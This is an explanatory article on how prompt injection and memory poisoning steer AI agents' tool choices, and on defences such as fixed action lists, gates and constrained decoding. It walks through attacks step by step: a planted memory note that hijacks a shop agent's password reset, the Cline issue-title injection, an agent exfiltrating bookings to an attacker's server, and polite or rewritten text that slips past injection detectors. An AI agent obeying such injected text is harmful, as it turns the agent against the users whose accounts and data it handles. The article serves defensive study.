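# How prompt injection influences the actions an AI agent selects, and how fixed action lists, blocklists and trust policies limit the damage

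## How text in the prompt becomes a choice of action

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker gets text into the model's prompt, which is all the input the model receives, and that text makes the model act against the intentions of its user or developer. When the target is a chatbot that only answers questions, the damage is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so an injection can also make it send emails, run programs or change records in ways that harm the people it works for.

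Nobody has yet found a way to make a language model reliably ignore injected text, so developers also put ordinary software between the model and its tools. This software can limit the model to a fixed list of actions, refuse actions on a blocklist, or apply a trust policy, which makes permission depend on how trustworthy the text in the prompt is. How much these restraints can achieve depends on how a sentence in an email or on a web page affects an agent's behaviour.

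### The agent loop

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that reads customers' messages, emails and notes stored from earlier conversations. The agent can take six actions: show an order, open a return, refund the original card, change the account's email address, send a password-reset link to that address, or pass the case to a person. Each action is one call to a tool together with its arguments, the details the tool needs. Changing the email address takes the new address as an argument, but sending the reset link takes no address because the link always goes to the one on file.

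Agents of this kind run in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would follow the same ones:

1. The software around the model assembles the prompt. In Codex the prompt opens with a system message, the definitions of the tools and the developer's instructions, and the user's request comes at the end. The shop's software would also put in any stored notes that bear on the case.
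2. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words, and generates more tokens. Turned back into text, these form either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. This step is action selection.
3. If the model has proposed a tool call, the software carries it out.
4. The software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

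The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The model proposes showing the order, and the software fetches it and adds the details to the prompt. Given those details, the model proposes opening a return. The software opens one and adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model then writes the customer a reply.

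Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the input for the agent's next choice, so a person who controls a web page or an email that the agent reads has some influence over what it does next. The influence can also last. In Codex, Bolin explains, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, until the conversation grows so long that the software replaces it with a condensed version. A single turn may include hundreds of tool calls, so an injected sentence can still be in the prompt when the model selects an action much later.

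A developer also cannot simply keep outside text away from the agent. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of how agents fail, that reading web pages, emails and database records is part of an agent's normal work. A support agent that could not read customers' messages would be useless to the shop.

### One sequence for instructions and data

Developers try to mark which text has authority by giving it a role. Every item in a Codex prompt has one, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Many agents also have a role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. But the role markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Training makes the model tend to respect them, which is a weaker protection than a rule that software enforces.

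Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weakly role markers can influence the role a model assigns to text. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five role markers, so that the probes could learn only from the markers. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the style of the writing outweighed the new label, and the probes still gave the messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and less than 20% probability of being tool output.

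The mismatch also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise that contained a hidden command to send a secret file to an outside server. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The agent sent the file in 2% of trials where the probes rated the command least like user text, and in 70% where they rated it most like user text. That is a correlation, but another of their experiments comes closer to showing a cause. They had a second model rephrase injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The share of successful attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

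Models resist many injections. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. A stronger attack on the same task raised the rate to between 56 and 70% on all of them. Ye and colleagues suggest that models have memorised what familiar attacks look like but have not learned to track where text comes from, which would account for good scores on known attacks and poor ones on new phrasings. They probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so this explanation may not fully apply to the largest systems. Whatever its cause, the jump is worrying because a low success rate for one attack was a poor guide to the rate for the next.

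### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, when developers were first building products on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Riley Goodside had shown that a request to translate a sentence could fail if the sentence contained an order to disregard the request. Willison, a software developer, saw this as a security problem because applications joined the developer's instructions and the user's text into one string, so a user could write text that displaced the instructions.

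In that example the injection is direct, because the attacker is the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In an indirect attack, the attacker never interacts with the application, but puts text where it is likely to retrieve it, such as a public web page, a code repository or an email, for somebody else's model to read. They demonstrated such attacks on their own GPT-4 test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page worked even when they were invisible to the person viewing it. The injected text could determine whether and how an application called its other tools.

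A customer who types a manipulative request into the shop's chat window is attempting a direct injection. A manipulative sentence in an email or stored note that the agent reads as part of its work is an indirect injection. Direct injection is the lesser problem for a personal assistant with access to one person's files, because users can only misuse their own assistant, but not for a support agent with power over every customer's account.

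### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a piece of SQL, and the database will execute it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

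In his first post, Willison hoped that model providers would offer separate inputs for instructions and data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to defeat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing design of language models.

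In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads security engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A database treats commands and stored values differently by design, so an engineer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Training it to favour instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be.

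David C instead compares the language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and says designers should plan for that. He advises them to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit the agent's actions with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model.

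This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, since a future design might separate instructions from data internally. But the measurements by Ye and colleagues support it, and a shop connecting an agent to its accounts today has to use existing models.

### An issue title that reached a release system

An incident in early 2026 shows how far-reaching the effects of a short piece of outside text can be. Cline is a coding agent distributed through npm, a public registry of software packages. The project used a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (problem reports) that people filed on its page on GitHub, a code-hosting site. According to Willison (2026), this second agent started whenever any user opened an issue, its prompt included the issue's title, and it was allowed to run shell commands and read and write files.

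The security researcher Khan (2026) reported in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this arrangement from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. A crafted title could make the agent run commands the attacker chose. The attacker could then interfere with the separate process that published new versions of Cline and steal its credentials. Khan stated in an update, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that he had tried the injection only on a copy of the project.

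On 17 February somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline. The project's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) confirms that they used a compromised publishing token, and that the package differed from the genuine one only in a script that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. A blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before the package was removed, and traces the stolen token to an injected issue title. *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by Snyk, a company that sells security tools, also attributes the release to an unknown actor who exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed eight days earlier.

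The sorting agent read a title, as its developers intended, and had a tool that could run almost any command, so nobody needed to break into it. The model could compose the harmful command itself, and an obvious response is to stop it from composing commands.

### Two permitted actions and a lost account

The shop's agent, by contrast, cannot run commands, and a support desk needs all six of its actions. But suppose an attacker has planted a note in its memory. According to the note, the address in the latest email should replace the one on file before a reset link goes out.

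The attacker now emails the shop from a new address, gives the name of a real customer and asks for help logging in. The software assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the email and the stored note. The model proposes changing the email address on the customer's account to the attacker's. The software makes the change and adds the confirmation to the prompt. The model then proposes sending a password-reset link, and the software sends it to the address on file, which is now the attacker's. The attacker uses the link to set a new password, which locks the customer out of the account.

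The shop permits both actions because customers do change their email addresses and forget their passwords. The harm comes from changing the address to one the attacker supplied and then resetting the password. The note does not look much like an attack, because it contains no order to ignore earlier instructions and states a rule that a careless shop might actually adopt. A model that has only memorised what familiar attacks look like would find little in it to recognise.

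Something similar happened at Instagram at the end of May 2026, although no note was planted. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for taking over accounts through Meta's AI support assistant were circulating on Telegram. In an accompanying video, the attacker asked the assistant to link the target account to a new email address, and the assistant sent that address a one-time code that allowed a password reset. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected in a breach notice filed in Maine, which is listed in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*.

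Meta blames a software bug rather than the assistant. According to CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked*, the company told regulators that the recovery tool had worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code had failed to check whether the reset request was going to the address already on the account. If so, a working check would have refused the mismatched address no matter what the attackers had persuaded the assistant to do.

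## How stored memory carries an injection into later sessions

The attacker who took over the customer's account relied on a note that was already in the support agent's memory. Most injected text lasts only until the session (a single conversation or task) ends, because the next session starts with a fresh prompt. But the software keeps long-term memory between sessions, so that an agent can recall a customer's preferences or how it solved a similar problem last month. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets their own content into this memory. The agent may then retrieve it many times without the attacker doing anything more.

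### From a web page to a later booking

A poisoned memory does harm only if the agent reads the hostile text, some form of it enters memory, the agent retrieves it in a later session, and it changes what the agent does. The stored version may differ from the original, since many agents summarise or rewrite what they save. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) defines success separately for writing, retrieving and using a memory, because an attack can fail at any of these steps and a single overall success rate would not show which one.

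In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the whole sequence on a travel assistant it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read web pages, and it had a separate memory for each user. A user gave the assistant a link that came from an attacker. The page contained instructions that were invisible to human readers, and the assistant answered the user as normal. When the session ended, the software had a language model summarise the conversation, including the text of the page, and saved a summary that contained the attacker's instructions. When the user came back days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking and also used its tool for reading web pages to send the details to the attacker's server.

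The attacker's text had arrived as tool output, but Bedrock Agents puts stored summaries among the top-priority system instructions of each new session. Even a model that followed role markers perfectly would therefore have given the text more weight in the second session than in the first.

This was a proof of concept, and Unit 42 had left Amazon's Guardrails filter switched off. Amazon replied that the filter is effective, and Unit 42 accepts that Bedrock's built-in safeguards can stop this particular attack.

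### Four ways text gets into memory

A summary at the end of a session is only one route. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four "write channels", which differ in what triggers the write and what determines the content:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given. Such instructions should come from the user, but the model may obey one it finds in an email.
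- The developer's prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant, and the model judges which incoming text fits.
- The software condenses a long conversation when the prompt fills up or the session ends, and the model chooses what to keep.
- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure, or skill, and follows it when a similar task comes up.

Only the explicit instruction channel requires someone to issue a command. In the other three, the model selects what to save, and Dash and colleagues note that agents typically don't check the text before storing it. They regard skills as the most dangerous target because a skill sets out steps for the agent to carry out. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, so a harmful step can become more entrenched over time.

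The attacker could have put the note in the shop's memory by writing to the shop weeks earlier and mentioning in passing that the shop always updates the address on file before sending a reset link. A model instructed to save useful information about procedures might well save that claim.

### Who can plant a memory

Early research gave the attacker more access than most attackers have. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) showed that a poisoned memory entry could hijack an agent's actions, but it assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store. The attacker in MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) needed only a conversation with the agent to trick it into saving a malicious plan. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra consider both assumptions unrealistic for a personal assistant, because an outsider would need the user's credentials to reach the assistant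 or its memory.

That objection is weaker for a support desk. The shop's agent routinely deals with strangers, and if it keeps one memory for all customers, a stranger can store text that the agent later retrieves while handling someone else's case. The account takeover depended on this shared memory. Unit 42's assistant kept each user's memory separate, so a poisoned page could affect only the user who had submitted it.

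Torres and colleagues tested an attacker who can only send emails and calendar invitations. Their office assistant already had a simulated working week in its memory, and it processed whatever arrived. In their illustrative example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

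Torres and colleagues ran 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, five times each. About 98% of the planted messages reached memory. The average activation rate, which measures how often the poisoned memory later changed the agent's behaviour, was about 60%. The lowest rate for any combination of design and model was 28%, for ExpeL running on a small Llama model. ExpeL stores records of past attempts at tasks, and the researchers think it treats them as examples more than as authoritative facts.

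The 98% is not very surprising, since these agents save nearly everything they process. The activation rate matters more, because an ordinary request from the user was enough to set off the attack. But the planted messages had to resemble later requests. When Torres and colleagues used a standard injection from AgentDojo, a common test suite, the agents stored it about as often but rarely retrieved it, and activation in later sessions ranged from 0 to 16.7%. An attacker therefore has to guess what users will ask the agent to do, which is easy at a support desk, where people ask for password resets every day.

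Some companies are already trying to plant memories in people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that aimed to influence an assistant's memory. Companies typically do this with a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses looking for favourable recommendations, and freely available software provides the code for the button.

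Microsoft counted attempts and does not say how many changed an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. These attacks are still hard to defend against because the link fills in the user's input box. The assistant therefore receives the injected text as part of the user's message, and a filter that examines only web pages and emails would not check it.

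### Commands and plain statements

Planted text can be an open command, such as an instruction on a web page to remember that the user prefers to skip a security check. It can also be a statement that looks like ordinary office information, such as a line in a document saying that staff normally confirm their passwords on a certain website. Or it can be a false record of a past task, which the agent may take as a precedent and copy. Dash and colleagues call attacks with recognisable patterns "strong-signal" and those without them, such as the shop's note, "weak-signal".

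To compare these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and the same open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent read poisoned text while carrying out a task. A second model then searched the agent's memory for the attacker's message or a paraphrase of it. If the message was there, a new session began with a related request, and the second model checked whether the agent's response reflected the planted text. Dash and colleagues call this last measure retrieval success, but it combines retrieving the memory with acting on it.

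| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: written | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plain statement of a "fact" | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
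| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

*MPBench results from Dash and colleagues, rounded. "Used later" is a share of the cases in which the write succeeded.*

The whole sequence succeeds about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, a rough estimate made by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the products.

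Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents handle memory. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, which shows most clearly with plain statements. It stored these in 65% of cases, compared with 8% for OpenClaw. HERMES also condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, a threshold that hostile text can easily reach. It loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is in the model's context whatever the user asks. OpenClaw loads saved memory only when the model calls a search tool.

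Saving generously and loading memories automatically help an agent with long projects, but they also make its memory easier to poison. The size of the effect is less certain. The two agents differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much each design choice contributes, and a different model might be more or less willing to save hostile text. For emails, Slack messages and web pages, the researchers also put the text directly into the prompt and told the agent it was untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. The agents saved hostile text despite that warning, but the rates could differ in a real deployment.

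### What injection detectors catch

One precaution is to scan incoming text for injections before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors on their attacks and on harmless examples. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to look for injected instructions, did best. It caught 84% of the strong-signal attacks but only 42.5% of the weak-signal ones, and it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text. PIGuard, a much smaller model, caught 52% of the strong-signal attacks and 18% of the weak-signal ones. CommandSans caught 68% and 28% but also flagged 45% of the harmless text, which would make it hard to use. DataFilter did worst, catching 29% and 11% while flagging more than half of the harmless text.

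Training PIGuard on examples of memory poisoning raised its detection of weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%, but its detection of strong-signal attacks fell slightly, to 48%. It still missed more than half of each kind. An adapted version of PromptArmor did no better on weak-signal attacks and worse on strong-signal ones.

Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap when they wrote each attack in two versions, one giving firm instructions and one politely describing a false state of affairs. PromptArmor's method, this time using GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the firm versions and 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter caught no attacks in either version. Because the two studies used different attacks and models, their agreement is good evidence that the weakness is not limited to one detector or one set of examples.

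A genuine email and an attack can use identical wording to say that a colleague has a new address, so a detector that reads only the email cannot tell them apart. Telling them apart depends on who sent the email and whether anybody has confirmed the change. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking text when the agent is about to store it and keeping a record of each memory's origin.

### Retrieving a memory and acting on it

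MPBench does not show whether a stored attack failed because the agent never retrieved it or because the model ignored it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval and the model's response separately in five memory systems. Its main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with each sequence confined to one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna and began every task with a fresh prompt, to which the software added any memories it had retrieved. The researchers inserted hostile text only once, in a tool result during the first task, so any later effect had to come through memory. They counted a later task as affected if the agent took a specific action the attacker wanted, such as transferring $10 to a given account.

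A-MEM, a system that stores a linked note for each session, retrieved some form of the hostile text in 89.84% of later tasks. When it did, the agent carried out the attacker's goal 23.39% of the time. The product of these rates, 0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.21, matches the 21% of later tasks that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues report as affected. The text came back so often that the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 46% of the sequences.

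That result came from simple hostile text. The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrite the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback on where earlier versions had failed. This model worked in a separate simulated environment, so it had no access to the benchmark's own tasks.

| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected |
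|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% |

*MemoryDojo results for the 93 same-domain sequences, rounded. The arrows run from the original text to the rewritten text.*

In A-MEM and Letta, most of the gain came from the last step, in which the model acts on the retrieved text. The software retrieved the rewritten text only slightly more often, but the model acted on it far more often once it was retrieved. A model's tendency to ignore crude injections in its memory is therefore little protection against an attacker who has time to experiment.

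In all five systems, the rewritten text also did more damage in later tasks than when the agent first read it. In A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of the tasks in which it first read the text and in 44% of later tasks. A developer who tests an agent only in the session where hostile text arrives could wrongly conclude that it is fairly safe.

A memory system can hinder an attack by failing to store or retrieve the hostile text. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and the original hostile text survived this step in 61% of runs, compared with about 98% or more in the other four systems. Graphiti stores whole sessions but retrieves only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but none of the statements it retrieved contained that text.

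In *Zombie Agents*, a different group, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), also found that rewriting filters out some attacks. Their attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its history word for word, about 12% when it stored its reflections on the history, and between 3 and 15% when it stored refined lessons. They warn against treating rewriting as a defence, because an attack that survives it may come out as a general rule for the agent to follow. The Mem0 results support this warning, since the share of runs in which the attack got into memory rose from 61% to 77% with the rewritten text.

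A poisoned memory can also lead to new ones. When an agent acts on it, the record of what the agent did may be saved to memory as a second entry containing the attacker's message. Among the A-MEM tasks that retrieved the rewritten text, 63% retrieved at least one entry that had acquired it after the first session. By then, deleting the original note would not have removed the attack. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the later entries may also make the instruction look like established practice.

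All of these sequences began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. The researchers then mixed tasks from all four domains, and the effect was smaller. In A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 22% of later tasks in the targeted domain and 3.5% of those in other domains. The researchers also ran the same mixed sequences with a memory that already held an average of 48 ordinary conversations. The share of later tasks affected fell from 8.2% to 4.7% in A-MEM, from 8.4% to 5.3% in Memora, and from 14.3% to zero in Letta.

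The attack succeeded less often mainly because A-MEM had more memories to choose from and retrieved the hostile text in 38% of later tasks instead of 70%. When the text was retrieved, the agent was as likely as before to act on it. An agent that has been in use for months is probably harder to poison than one in a short test, because it has stored more memories.

This is only slightly reassuring for the shop. Even with the long history, the agent using Memora carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of the sequences, and one success is enough to steal an account. The benchmark also measures the effect on whatever tasks come next, whereas the shop's note matters only when somebody asks for help logging in. Such a request closely resembles the note, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve it. The attacker can send the request themselves and try again if it fails.

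## Letting the model select from fixed actions but not write new ones

The injected issue title in the Cline incident did so much damage because the sorting agent could write its own shell commands. Sorting issues doesn't require shell commands. If the agent had only been able to attach one of ten prewritten labels, the same title could at worst have made it choose the wrong label.

A select-don't-synthesise boundary is a software-enforced rule that lets the model pick from actions developers have defined in advance, but not compose its own commands, code or queries. The research literature mostly calls this design the action-selector pattern. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues use that name in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) and compare the pattern to a "switch" statement, which runs one of several prewritten blocks of code depending on a value.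 Their pattern also restricts what the model may read, and their claim that it makes an agent immune to injection depends on that restriction.

### From an identifier to prewritten code

The shop's developers could build the boundary like this:

1. They write an ordinary function for each of the six actions and give it a short identifier, such as "open_return".
2. The prompt describes the actions, and the model returns one identifier with any arguments.
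3. A gate, which is ordinary software between the model and its tools, looks the identifier up in a table. If the table has no such entry, the gate refuses the action.
4. The gate validates the arguments. An order number, for example, must have the right format and belong to the customer in question.
5. The gate runs the prewritten function with the validated arguments.

The table is an allowlist, so any action not listed in it is refused. If the model returns a shell command, the lookup fails and the command never runs. A developer can easily undo this protection by adding a fallback, such as passing unrecognised output to a shell.

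The gate should take the customer's identity from the login session, because an attacker might persuade the model to supply somebody else's account number. *Securing AI agents and tool calls* (2025), a guide from Google's app-development platform Firebase, recommends passing this information to each tool in a separate context object, so that the model never has to infer it. The guide also recommends running tools with the user's own limited privileges where possible, in case a user finds a way around the first measure. Neither measure helps much with the account takeover, because customers who have lost their passwords cannot log in, and without a session the gate cannot identify them.

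An attacker might also manipulate the agent's reply to the customer, for example by inserting a malicious link. The security consultancy Reversec prevents this in its sample programs, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Code Samples*, where the action selector can choose a predefined tool and its arguments but cannot generate conversational text for the user.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, formally define a similar sequence, which they call "propose, decide, execute". Their "finite action calculus" has a finite set of action types, a type system for the parameters, a set of policy conditions and an authorisation function, σ. Given an action, its parameters and the context, σ returns "allow" or "deny". According to their theorem, if σ is deterministic and uses no language model, and every action passes through it,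 then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action outside the set or one that σ denies.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is useful in practice mainly for the conditions it sets. The guarantee no longer holds if the model can reach a tool without going through the gate. It also covers only forbidden actions, and Bhattarai and Vu point out that a user who is allowed to send emails can still send harmful ones.

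### Instructions, validation and constrained decoding

A developer's prompt instruction to use only the six actions clarifies the model's task but doesn't enforce the limit, because the instruction sits in the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's text. If the surrounding software runs whatever the model writes, a persuasive injection can still make the model produce an action outside the six.

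Schema validation enforces the list. The model replies in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and a schema specifies which fields must be present and what values each may hold. Software then checks the reply against the schema and rejects it if it doesn't match. The model can still write a shell command, but the software will not act on it.

Constrained decoding works earlier, while the model is generating its reply. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to one. If V is the set of tokens the schema allows next, an allowed token t has the new probability

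p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over every token u in V.

In *OpenAI Structured Outputs*, Willison notes that tools such as jsonformer and llama.cpp could already produce structured outputs with open-weight models, and presumes that OpenAI uses the same technique.

OpenAI's earlier "JSON mode" made valid JSON more likely but, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, did not guarantee that a reply would match a particular schema. In OpenAI's test with complex schemas, an older model, gpt-4-0613, complied less than 40% of the time, while a 2024 model with Structured Outputs complied every time. Newtuple's summary, *OpenAI Structured Outputs*, gives a score of 93% before OpenAI added constrained decoding. Even a 7% failure rate matters for security, because an attacker can search for inputs that cause failures. The test measured only formatting, though, and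 a correctly formatted refund request can still send money to a fraudster.

Constrained decoding can also make the software likely to take an action that the model rated very unlikely. Suppose that each of the shop's actions is a single token, and an injection leads the model to put 99% of its probability on the start of a shell command, 0.6% on a refund and 0.4% on a return. Excluding the command raises the refund's probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%, so the software would probably issue a refund. Schema validation alone would have rejected the shell command and left a record that something was wrong. A developer who uses constrained decoding should at least include a safe option, such as passing the case to a person, although the model may not choose it.

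Developers can use both methods, and they still need the gate's checks when they use constrained decoding. A schema can require an order number to have eight digits, but checking whose order it is requires a database lookup.

### How much the model may write

A short list of tools can still allow a very large number of actions, because the same tool called with different arguments is a different action. The table lists arrangements from most to least restrictive.

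| What the model supplies | Example at the shop | What an attacker who controlled the output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Only an identifier | Pass the case to a person | Trigger any action on the list |
| A value from a fixed set | Open a return for one of this customer's orders | Also apply an action to the wrong order |
| Values for slots in a template | Search for orders between two dates | Also choose any values that the slots accept |
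| Free text | Change the email address to whatever the model writes | Also supply an address or message of their own |
| A shell command | Run a program on the shop's server | Do almost anything the agent's account on the server permits |

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed sets of values and fixed schemas because they remove free-form channels that an attacker could use to pass instructions or data. It warns that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

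Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a template that is a predefined SQL query with placeholders for the agent to fill in. If the software runs this as a parameterised query, a value cannot become part of the command. Bhattarai and Vu use parameterised queries as a precedent for their whole design. The comparison is sounder here than it was for the model's prompt, because ordinary software keeps the command and the values apart after the model has finished. This separation protects the database from the model's output, but malicious instructions in the input can still influence the model.

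A developer who counts an agent's tools can easily overlook their free-text arguments. In documentation for its Agent Framework, Microsoft describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues, much like Cline's. It has three tools: one posts comments, one reads files, and one writes files so that the agent can correct obvious typos. If the writing tool accepts any text for any file, an attacker could use it to change the project's code. Bhattarai and Vu's example of a finite action calculus, for a research assistant, has only six action types. One of them sends an email with a recipient, subject and body that the model chooses, so the number of possible emails is practically unlimited and the example needs further rules about what they may contain.

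Restricting a shell to a few approved commands also provides less protection than it appears to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent limited to commands such as "find", which searches for files, could still run arbitrary code if the software does not clean up the arguments properly. For example, "find" has an option that runs another program on every file it locates.

### Counting what an attacker could reach

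In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a presentation from NVIDIA's AI red team, Lynch and Harang (2025) warn that attackers can potentially control the model that drives an agent, and advise developers to be very careful about which tools the agent can access. If the set of actions is small enough, a developer can examine everything an attacker could make the agent do.

Suppose the model supplies no arguments to any of the shop's six actions. The software identifies the customer and order for each case, and the action that changes the email address replaces it with the address that sent the latest email. The model then has six possible first steps, 6 × 6 = 36 sequences of two steps and 6³ = 216 sequences of three. A person who spent a minute on each three-step sequence could review all 216 in under four hours.

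That review should uncover the account takeover, because in 16 of the 216 sequences a password-reset link follows a change of address. The reviewer would have to read the code behind the identifiers, since in this version the shop's code takes the attacker's address from the email and the model never writes it. Removing arguments limits what the model can output, but it does not make the prewritten functions safe.

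If the model can choose among a customer's 20 orders when it shows an order, opens a return or makes a refund, those three actions become 60. Adding the other three actions makes 63, so there are 63³ = 250,047 sequences of three steps. Nobody would read them all, but a program could check each one against a rule. A reviewer could also reason about the original 216 patterns, as long as the functions treat all 20 orders alike.

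The developers can no longer review the possibilities one by one if the model can write even one free-text argument. If the model writes the new email address itself, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible addresses even when it may use only eight lower-case letters at a single email provider. The number of three-step sequences rises to about 9 × 10³³. The developers can still set rules for the argument, such as accepting only an address that the customer has already confirmed.

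Longer sessions similarly increase the number of action sequences to review. Six actions without arguments can form more than 60 million different ten-step sequences, so a developer who wants a complete review also has to limit how many actions the agent may take in one session.

### What a fixed list costs

The loss of usefulness is clearest in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case study of an assistant that organises files on a user's computer. A user might ask it to find all tax-related PDFs and move them to a folder. The attacker controls the contents or names of some files. With full shell access, the assistant could in principle do every task, but any file it read might contain instructions that made it run harmful code. It might also delete many files by accident. Asking the user to approve each command would be tedious, and many users would not understand what they were approving.

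If the developers hardcode the commands, the model only translates the user's request into one of them and never reads the files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design "trivially immune" to prompt injection. They also concede that it mostly loses the ability to search by meaning, which was the reason for using a language model, and leaves most of the work to the developers. For example, a command that moves every PDF with "tax" in its name would miss a tax return saved as "scan_0041".

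Another version of the assistant recovers some of that ability. A separate copy of the model reads each file and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A controlling model acts on these answers without seeing any file. A malicious file can then affect only what happens to itself, although the assistant might still move it to the wrong place. This works for tasks that can be divided into one small decision per file, but many tasks cannot.

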